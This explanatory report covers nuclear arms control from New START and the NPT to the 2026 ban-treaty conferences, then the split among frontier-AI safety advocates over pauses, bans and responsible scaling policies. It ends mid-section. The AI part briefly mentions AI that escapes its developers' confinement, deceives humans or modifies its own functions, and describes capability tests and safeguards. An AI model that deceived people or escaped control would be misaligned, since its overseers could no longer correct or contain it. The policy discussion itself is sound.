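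In November the administration added another $5 billion to the plan. Kyl announced the same week that too little time was left to ratify the treaty that year. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Kyl's Nuclear Non-Starter* said the announcement came "without warning" after months of concessions. Kyl and Corker (2010), in *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, told their Republican colleagues that they could not support reductions without adequate attention to modernising both the weapons and the plants that support them.

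The directors of the three laboratories then weakened Kyl's position. On 1 December they wrote that the enlarged plan gave "adequate support" to the arsenal under the new limits, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex* reported. In a letter of 20 December, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2010), Obama assured four senators from both parties that he now expected to spend more than $85 billion over ten years. Two days later the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Kyl voted against it, but thirteen Republicans voted for it, including Bob Corker, who had written the memo with Kyl.

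### Whether the money was coming anyway

In its defence, the administration said it would have rebuilt the weapons complex even without the treaty. Obama had promised in Prague to maintain the arsenal. In April 2010, before Kyl set his terms, the White House (2010) said it was seeking "substantial investments" in the plants and their workers. The existing missile submarines were wearing out, and the Arms Control Association's *New START and Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* noted that the armed forces were already developing a new fleet, at an expected cost of $85 billion, and planning a new cruise missile for bombers.

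The $80 billion plan for the warhead complex was almost 15 per cent above existing spending, so about $10 billion of it was new money. In November the administration added about $5 billion, bringing the new money to roughly $15 billion. That addition was plainly meant to win support for the treaty, because it came after Kyl questioned the plan. The initial $10 billion is harder to classify. Obama asked for the first instalment two months before he signed the treaty, but also two months after the 41 senators had told him what they expected.

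Abolitionists could grant all this and still dislike the outcome. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Republican Go-To Guy on Nukes Keeps Obama Administration Twisting in the Wind* described Kyl as pairing a modest treaty with "a huge cash bonanza" for maintaining and upgrading the weapons. During the campaign for ratification, the Arms Control Association had to argue that the nuclear weapons budget was already generous to show that Kyl's demands were excessive. Falk's charge that arms control makes the arsenals respectable fits this episode better than most, since a group founded to restrain nuclear weapons was vouching for the money to maintain them. But rejecting the treaty would not have stopped the spending, because the senators who opposed it mostly wanted to spend more.

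The bargain was also hard to enforce. At the end of 2011 Congress gave the weapons complex about $400 million less than Obama had requested under the plan. Spending rose steeply only later. In December 2013 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces of every kind, including submarines, missiles and bombers, would cost $355 billion over ten years. Its estimate of April 2025, for the years 2025 to 2034, was $946 billion:

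| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating and supporting the forces | 357 |
| New missiles, submarines, bombers and their warheads | 309 |
| Laboratories and factories | 72 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 79 |
| Likely cost overruns | 129 |

Inflation accounts for some of the difference, and a new submarine or missile costs most when factories begin to produce it. Even so, a $5 billion concession in 2010 is far too small to explain the increase, and three later administrations kept the programmes going. Both facts support the view that most of the modernisation was coming anyway. The spending that Republicans obtained in 2010 has also outlasted the treaty that Democrats obtained, which expired after 15 years.

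### Egeland's reading of the op-eds

Egeland argues that the four statesmen restated the assumptions on which the existing nuclear order rests, although most commentators credited them with reviving disarmament. In his account, abolition serves as a distant ideal that everyone can endorse, while deterrence by "responsible" powers remains necessary for now. He argues that the next few years always look uniquely dangerous, usually because of terrorists or rogue states. The remedy is then a list of practical steps, usually beginning with the test ban, that experts have recommended since the 1960s.

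He calls this an ideology in the sense of a map that people use to find their way, and he does not accuse the four of insincerity. He argues that their assumptions defeat their goal. If the United States must keep nuclear weapons as long as dangerous actors might acquire them, it will always have a reason to put off disarmament, because someone always might.

One of his examples is stronger than he makes it. In 2009 a new German government promised to seek the removal of the American nuclear weapons on its soil. Three former British and American officials rebuked it for wanting "others to risk nuclear retaliation on its behalf", and Germany eventually backed down. One of the three, the former NATO secretary general George Robertson, had signed "Start Worrying and Learn to Ditch the Bomb", a British article supporting the four Americans, in June 2008. He could reply that he wanted NATO and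 Russia to remove such weapons together, as the four had proposed, but the German attempt still left the weapons in place.

The 2010 and 2013 articles fit Egeland's description closely, especially once funding the arsenal became a condition of reducing it. The 2011 article fits less well. Egeland says that people within this ideology do not challenge the legitimacy of deterrence, but in that article the four argued that relying on nuclear threats gives other countries an excuse to acquire the bomb. His theory is also hard to test, because any proposal short of immediate prohibition can count as part of the order. It would be more convincing if he could show that the op-eds drew supporters away from a bolder plan that was gaining support, but hardly any such plan existed in Washington in 2007.

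### From suspension to Shenzhen

Both countries met New START's limits by February 2018, and in February 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. By then inspections had stopped because of the Covid pandemic, and they never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that Washington wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Russia said it would stay within the limits but stopped exchanging data, and the United States soon stopped too.

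In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had nevertheless informally agreed not to exceed the limits for six months. Lewis pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, both Russia and the United States could do more or less what they liked.

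He expected American submarines to start carrying more warheads at sea, and thought the Russians would not know. To comply with New START, the navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, a change Lewis believes is fairly easy to reverse. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to make tubes usable again, but barred anyone from committing the money before March 2026. Missiles in the 56 tubes could carry up to 448 warheads.

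The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) foresaw an "unprecedented three-way buildup" and reported that Russia, China and the United States are all developing new nuclear weapons for regional wars. China is enlarging its strategic arsenal, the Pentagon is working on new missile interceptors, and Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the United States or Russia has exceeded the old limits. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) offers a reason the treaty could not restrain them. After the Cold War, governments decided they needed fewer weapons and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. When relations soured, they began to think they needed more.

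On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. In a short "declaration toward peace" they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. China had rejected three-way arms control talks since 2019, so agreeing to any three-way dialogue may be a small concession. But the declaration set no limits, and the five recognised nuclear powers have held similar talks since 2010 with little result. In 2022 the same five had gone further, naming a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

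Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the Shenzhen meeting a missed opportunity. He wants the five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces to improve the chances of negotiating cuts. His proposal is weaker than the one Randall Forsberg made to two governments in 1980, because the five could keep replacing old weapons with new ones.

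## Step-by-step disarmament against a ban treaty

New START was a bargain between two governments, but the nuclear powers also had obligations to nearly all the others under the NPT. That treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. All but five of them promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China accepted a duty to negotiate on disarmament.

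From the 1990s, diplomats tried to fulfil that duty through the step-by-step approach, a sequence of limited measures that the nuclear-armed states accept. In 2017, 122 governments turned to a prohibition-first approach, which means outlawing the weapons before the nuclear-armed states agree, and using stigma and law to press them to disarm.

### The promise in Article VI

Article VI obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarmament and leaves open whether nuclear disarmament has to wait for the abolition of armies. ICAN's *NGO Statement* (2026), from European members of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, quotes the article as promising "general and complete nuclear disarmament", a phrase that does not appear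 in it. The campaigners' appeal to the International Court of Justice is better supported. In a 1996 advisory opinion, which does not bind governments, the court's judges held unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them.

The nuclear powers have read the NPT in nearly the opposite way. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (Egeland, 2022) quotes Tony Blair as saying the treaty made "absolutely clear that Britain has the right to possess nuclear weapons". When the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, a British official said they had extended that right indefinitely. The treaty defines which states count as nuclear powers, but it does not give them a right to remain so.

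Egeland (2025), in *The Struggle for Abolition*, argues that Article VI was "next to worthless" as protection against other countries' bombs, but let governments without the bomb call themselves "equal in waiting". When those governments lost patience, the nuclear powers could often calm them with new promises, especially while the treaty still commanded respect. Egel (2025), in *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, points out that wanting recognition may lead governments to undervalue cuts that the superpowers negotiate without them. Many scorned SALT I, which took effect, but welcomed SALT II, which never did.

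### Scoring the thirteen steps

In 1995, the nuclear powers won permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising to conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests and to hold talks on another to stop the production of bomb materials. Five years later, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament.

| Step agreed in 2000 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
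|---|---|---|
| 1. Bring the test-ban treaty into force | Nine states whose ratification it needs are still missing | Failed |
| 2. Hold no tests in the meantime | The five have announced none since 1996, but North Korea has tested six times | Largely kept |
| 3. Negotiate a treaty on bomb materials within five years | Negotiations never began | Failed |
| 4. Set up a body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva | Discussion groups since 2018, but no negotiations | Partly kept |
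| 5. Make reductions irreversible | The United States has kept warheads in reserve and thousands of plutonium cores | Failed |
| 6. Give an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate the arsenals | Given, but with no plan | Words only |
| 7. Bring START II into force, conclude START III and preserve the ABM Treaty | None of these happened | Failed |
| 8. Let the IAEA verify surplus American and Russian weapons material under a three-way scheme | The scheme ended in 2002, unused | Failed |
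| 9. Cut arsenals, disclose more and rely less on the weapons | American and Russian stockpiles fell, but China's grew and Britain raised its ceiling in 2021 | Partly kept |
| 10. Put other surplus material under verification | Some American material; Russia suspended a plutonium agreement in 2016 | Partly kept |
| 11. Reaffirm general and complete disarmament as the final goal | Reaffirmed, but with no negotiations | Words only |
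| 12. Report regularly on progress | The five have reported unevenly | Partly kept |
| 13. Develop better verification methods | Several governments have run joint research and exercises | Kept |

By this count, five steps failed, four were partly successful, two produced only words and two went reasonably well. The failures include every step that required a new treaty to take effect. Most of the reductions under step 9 came from the presidents' own decisions.

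The rules for the two main treaties make failure likely. The test ban takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 10 per cent. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the nine holdouts include the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Conference on Disarmament, which would negotiate a halt to the production of bomb materials, works by consensus. It agreed in 2009 to start talks, but Pakistan then blocked them because a halt would have made India's larger stock permanent.

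The treaty's 2005 review conference ended without agreement. The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. Many repeated steps agreed in 2000, including the test ban and the treaty on bomb materials, and hardly any had a deadline. Defenders of the step-by-step approach can fairly say that it was never properly tried, since the nuclear-armed states did not take the steps. Critics see their failure to do so as the main fault of a method that depends on those states' consent.

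### From the humanitarian conferences to the vote of 2017

The 2010 conference also acknowledged that any use of nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic humanitarian consequences". Ritchie (2022), in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, describes how Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland used that statement as the basis for a new kind of diplomacy. They wanted governments to discuss what the weapons do to people, a subject on which countries without nuclear weapons could speak with as much authority as countries that had them.

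Norway held the first conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, with 127 governments. Mexico held another in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146, and Austria a third in Vienna that December, with 158. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the first two, but the United States and Britain came to Vienna. Relief agencies and scientists told the delegates that no state or international body could cope with the casualties of even one nuclear explosion in a city.

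At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Treaties already prohibited biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but no worldwide treaty prohibited nuclear weapons, the most destructive of all. Eventually, 127 governments endorsed the pledge.

A United Nations working group took up the idea of a ban in Geneva in 2016, without the nuclear-armed states. American allies proposed continuing with limited measures. In August the group voted by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations on a ban. In October a General Assembly committee backed negotiations by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions. North Korea voted in favour, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Before that vote the United States urged its NATO allies to oppose the plan outright, warning that a ban could disrupt the alliance's nuclear planning.

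On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Netherlands, the only NATO member to join the negotiations, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

### What the treaty forbids, and how an owner could join

The TPNW prohibits its members from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their soil, or help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. The ban on threats rules out deterrence, including for a country that relies on an ally's arsenal. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing under their jurisdiction, and clean up contaminated land.

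A nuclear-armed state has two ways to join:

- **Destroy, then join.** The state eliminates its arsenal first. An international authority that the members appoint then verifies that it has done so and that it has not diverted nuclear material.
- **Join, then destroy.** The state takes its weapons off operational status at once and destroys them under a legally binding plan with fixed dates.

The treaty's members set the deadlines at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A state that joins before disarming has ten years to destroy its weapons and can ask for up to five more. A country that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

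The treaty leaves most of the difficulties of a disarmed world for later. It does not specify how inspectors would find a few hidden warheads or who would punish a violator. A member that is not at war can withdraw on twelve months' notice, which is longer than the NPT's three months but still gives it a legal way to rebuild an arsenal. The drafters could reply that it made little sense to write detailed rules for dismantling arsenals without the nuclear-armed states. Campaigners had circulated a full model convention on elimination in 1996, and governments ignored it because those states had not consented.

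### How a ban without the owners is supposed to work

Campaigners expect a ban treaty to mark nuclear weapons as illegitimate, as earlier treaties did for poison gas and landmines. Banks and pension funds that avoid prohibited weapons would then stop financing the companies that make them. Voters in countries allied with nuclear-armed states would ask why their governments rely on weapons that most of the world has outlawed, and those governments would become less willing to host the weapons or plan for their use. Nuclear-armed states would find possession more expensive and embarrassing, and their domestic opponents of the bomb would gain an argument against it.

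ICAN, which brought campaign groups together behind the ban and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, applies Falk's legitimation objection in its diplomacy. It rejects any role for arms control as a way to make possession acceptable. Its director, Melissa Parke, told the treaty's members in November 2026 that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

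Ritchie bases his account of the strategy on the political scientist Robert Cox's idea that an international order depends on material power, ideas and institutions that support one another. Countries without nuclear weapons have little material power over those that have them, but they can challenge the ideas and build rival institutions. Ritchie distinguishes these countries from Western reformers, who want abolition eventually but accept deterrence for now and work with the nuclear powers. In his view, attempts to "build bridges" between the two sides fail because they disagree about what nuclear weapons are, and changing the sequence of disarmament steps would not settle that disagreement.

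Ritchie, who worked with the UN's disarmament research institute in support of the treaty from 2013 to 2018, may overstate the division. *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* came from the twelve governments of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which still promote the test ban and a treaty on bomb materials. Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines belong to that group and have also joined the TPNW, so governments, at least, can support both approaches at once.

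In a 2022 article, Egeland examines what has made states give up weapons. He looks for examples close to a "hard case", in which a state eliminates its whole arsenal even though a large industry profits from it and the public believes in it, but none fits completely.

| Case | Complete elimination | Strong vested interests | Public belief in the weapons or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes | Largely | Hardly |
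| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| American and Russian reductions | No | Partly at most | No |
| States that abandoned a bomb programme | Partly at most | Partly at most | No |
| Bans on other weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Britain's abolition of its slave trade | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly |

South Africa had built its bombs in secret, so its leaders never had to talk the public out of believing in their value. In Ukraine, a senior official called disarmament "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". Egeland finds that stigma against nuclear weapons preceded change in every case of renunciation, while the security situation varied. Sweden, for example, dropped its programme during a Soviet build-up. He concludes that stigma is a necessary condition for disarmament, and that states usually disarm on their own. He argues that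 American and Russian reductions are poor evidence about abolition because governments can reduce their arsenals without questioning deterrence.

Looking only at successes is a reasonable way to search for a necessary condition, but cannot show that stigma is enough. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all faced pressure over their weapons and kept them. The larger difficulty is that the stigma in the South African and post-Soviet cases came mainly from the NPT, which Egeland describes as a brake on disarmament by the five recognised powers. Those five helped enforce the treaty against others with sanctions, money and diplomatic recognition. In the post-Soviet cases, the United States also used a protocol to START I, an ordinary arms control treaty. The TPNW's members cannot reward or penalise Washington or Moscow in comparable ways.

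### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that the treaty binds no state that has nuclear weapons. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. Supporters never expected them to join early, so their refusal does not refute the theory behind the treaty, but it means the treaty's success depends entirely on indirect effects.

A second complaint is that the treaty puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* page directs supporters to an appeal for cities and a pledge for members of parliament, which are of little use in Russia, China or North Korea. E. P. Thompson and the freeze campaign had the same problem in the 1980s. Critics add that the treaty members' 2022 declaration condemned all nuclear threats without naming Russia, which had been making them since it invaded Ukraine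 that February.

ICAN's best answer is that autocracies care what other governments think, even if they can ignore their own citizens. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and China, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". ICAN says earlier work by the TPNW's members helped make that wording possible. But Russia's most important partners, China and India, had their own reasons to discourage nuclear use, and neither has joined the treaty.

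The third objection, that the ban might weaken the NPT, has held up least well. Critics feared that governments would abandon or neglect the older treaty. No state has left it for the TPNW, which requires members to keep at least the nuclear inspections they already accept. The NPT's review conferences have failed since 2015, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failures to other disputes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

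### Evidence of effects

Polls show wide support for the treaty. The political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found in a 2020 study that about 75 per cent of Japanese adults wanted their country to join and 18 per cent were opposed. They also gave randomly chosen respondents different arguments against joining, but these did not overturn the majority. In their experiment with 1,219 Americans, criticism of the treaty reduced support for it. Neither experiment tested whether the treaty has made anyone less willing to rely on nuclear weapons.

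Opinion on the weapons themselves has moved the other way, at least in Germany. In a June 2022 poll for German public television, 52 per cent wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in the country, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explains the change. If so, it affected German opinion more than five years of efforts to stigmatise the weapons.

The financial evidence is mixed. ABP, a very large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 banks, insurers and funds financing these companies in a 2021 report, and 260 in a 2025 report. Over the same period, the financing rose from about $685 billion to nearly $800 billion. Higher share prices account for some of the increase, and some investors had excluded nuclear weapons long before the treaty.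 But a company whose total financing is growing has little reason to stop making nuclear weapons.

Allied governments are the most direct test of whether public support for the treaty changes policy, since the campaigners expected them to feel the pressure first. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022. The Netherlands stayed away from the second, in 2023, and the other three from the third, in March 2025. The Arms Control Association reported that Japan did not attend the third meeting either. Yet 75 per cent of the Japanese public supported the treaty, and the organisation of Japan's atomic bomb survivors had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. This suggests that public support does not easily become policy.

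Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. Egel notes that the Swedish prime minister has since said the country might allow nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave even the landmine treaty, the campaigners' favourite precedent, citing the threat from Russia. Stigma can apparently weaken when a government feels endangered. Supporters can still argue that nine years is a short time, since the campaign against the British slave trade took about twenty.

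### Two conferences in 2026

The NPT's eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May without agreement, as the previous two had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy". He never submitted the final draft for adoption because he knew there was no consensus. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

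The final draft shows that the nuclear powers would have promised little even without the issue of Iran. It had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including no first use, a successor to New START, a halt to the production of bomb materials and criticism of larger arsenals. The negotiators also dropped the statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. Most other governments still kept support for the test ban in the text, despite American opposition.

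The TPNW's first review conference met in the same city from 30 November to 4 December, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. The treaty then had 75 members, well short of the 122 countries that voted for it, and 26 more signatories. Together these made up a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) also lists NATO countries, South Korea, Japan and Australia as outside the treaty. Australia planned to send an observer, according to a headline in the newsletter that carried Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From the prohibition of nuclear weapons to their abolition") (2026).

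The members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). One decision set up a voluntary scheme to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but the members put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. They also agreed on a plan to recruit more members, according to ICAN's account in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026).

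These governments agreed more easily because none of them had nuclear weapons to give up. Any of the five nuclear powers could block a promise to disarm at the NPT conference, whereas nobody at the TPNW conference wanted to block one, but nobody there could have carried it out. Helping people harmed by nuclear tests is the one part of the treaty that its members can do without the nuclear-armed states, and the main obstacle to that was money.

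Libby Flatoff, speaking for the Arms Control Association, told the conference that the treaty had strengthened norms against nuclear threats and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". In the association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), she asked the treaty's members to campaign together for a freeze on the size of nuclear forces, new talks between Washington and Moscow, and continued restraint on testing. The association was asking governments committed to abolition to press for arms control as the first step towards it. Parke had told the same conference that nobody could manage nuclear weapons responsibly.

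## The split over frontier AI: stopping it or scaling it under conditions

People who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also disagree about what limits to seek on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One camp wants governments to stop companies from making these models much more powerful, and above all from building superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The other would let development continue as long as developers test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards to match. A developer's published commitment to do this is called a responsible scaling policy.

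### How the camps separated

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit organisation, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many supporters of the pause signed it. So did the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It was easy for both sides to sign because the statement didn't propose a remedy.

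On 22 October 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control and the public strongly supports developing it. The full text appears in a press release by Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

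Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says he invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign, and none did. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) concluded that the people who signed the 2023 sentence now formed two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B wants nobody to race for it. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines.

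Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied beneath the post that he would not sign, though he encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to. He said AI needed thoughtful regulation, but that superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another reader objected to the division itself. He wanted to seek global coordination while preparing for its failure, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone.

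Tegmark's question about racing separates the two programmes, but his claim about voluntary commitments has become less accurate. By late 2026 Amodei, who clearly belongs to Camp A, was asking Congress for binding law.

### Pauses, conditional bans and a permanent ban

A pause ends on a set date or once a defined task is complete. A conditional ban ends when its safety conditions hold, which may never happen. A permanent ban has no such conditions, although a later legislature could repeal it.

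| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Six months, or longer if governments stepped in |
| FLI statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| PauseAI | Advanced general-purpose AI development | Knowing how to keep superintelligence safe and under control |
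| ControlAI's plan | Development of superintelligence | At least 20 years, used to build international institutions |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence | Confidence that development can resume without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders-Casar bill, first part | Advanced AI development | A new federal agency with working rules and reviews |
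| Sanders-Casar bill, second part | Superintelligence | Nothing |

Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. By the definitions above it is a conditional ban, and the second condition makes it stricter than a safety standard, because the public could still refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. One reader of Tegmark's post said he would gladly have signed a statement with only the first condition.

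PauseAI, a campaign with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable AI systems, eventually based on a binding treaty, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. Its leaders set out their strategy in da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The pause would last until humanity could control superintelligence, which makes it a conditional ban. The leaders call the pause a tool and say they would back a better one, but they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". They also accept that one country pausing alone is not a long-term solution.

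Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs visible public support, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and a movement able to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI works on public support, political will and building such a movement. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest, in London, drew only 300 people.

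It leaves most of the policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). ControlAI lobbies politicians in London and elsewhere. Its 2024 paper *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would also prohibit AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can escape the computer system its developers confine it to.

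MIRI, a Californian institute that has studied the control of superintelligence for more than two decades, published the most detailed plan in November 2025. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor smaller ones down to 10<sup>22</sup>. They would also supervise any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and outlaw research that makes AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the ceiling is roughly a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing AI.

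### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. In March, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation.

Sanders and Casar's new bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a pause on advanced AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Individuals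 who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The government would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill's definition is much broader than FLI's, which requires a superintelligence to outperform everyone at most tasks. The bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would therefore outlaw a model that only equalled people at many tasks, as today's best models arguably do already. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI.

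Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Casar said he did not mean to pause all AI, but the bill would have to specify more clearly which systems it bans for his assurance to hold.

Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict supported it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer in favour of it, and described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

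### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. The reasoning has four steps, which a biological example makes easier to follow.

1. The developer defines a capability threshold, such as a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon.
2. Staff and outside experts test whether a model has that ability, during training and before release.
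3. If it does, or if they cannot rule it out, the developer adds the safeguards assigned to that threshold. These might include filters on dangerous answers and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release or pauses training.

In May 2025 Anthropic reached the third step with Claude Opus 4. Its testers could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons, so the company released it with stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

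OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The fourth step makes such a policy a conditional halt, because without it a developer has promised only to measure the danger and try to limit it.

### Whether Anthropic's promise to pause survives

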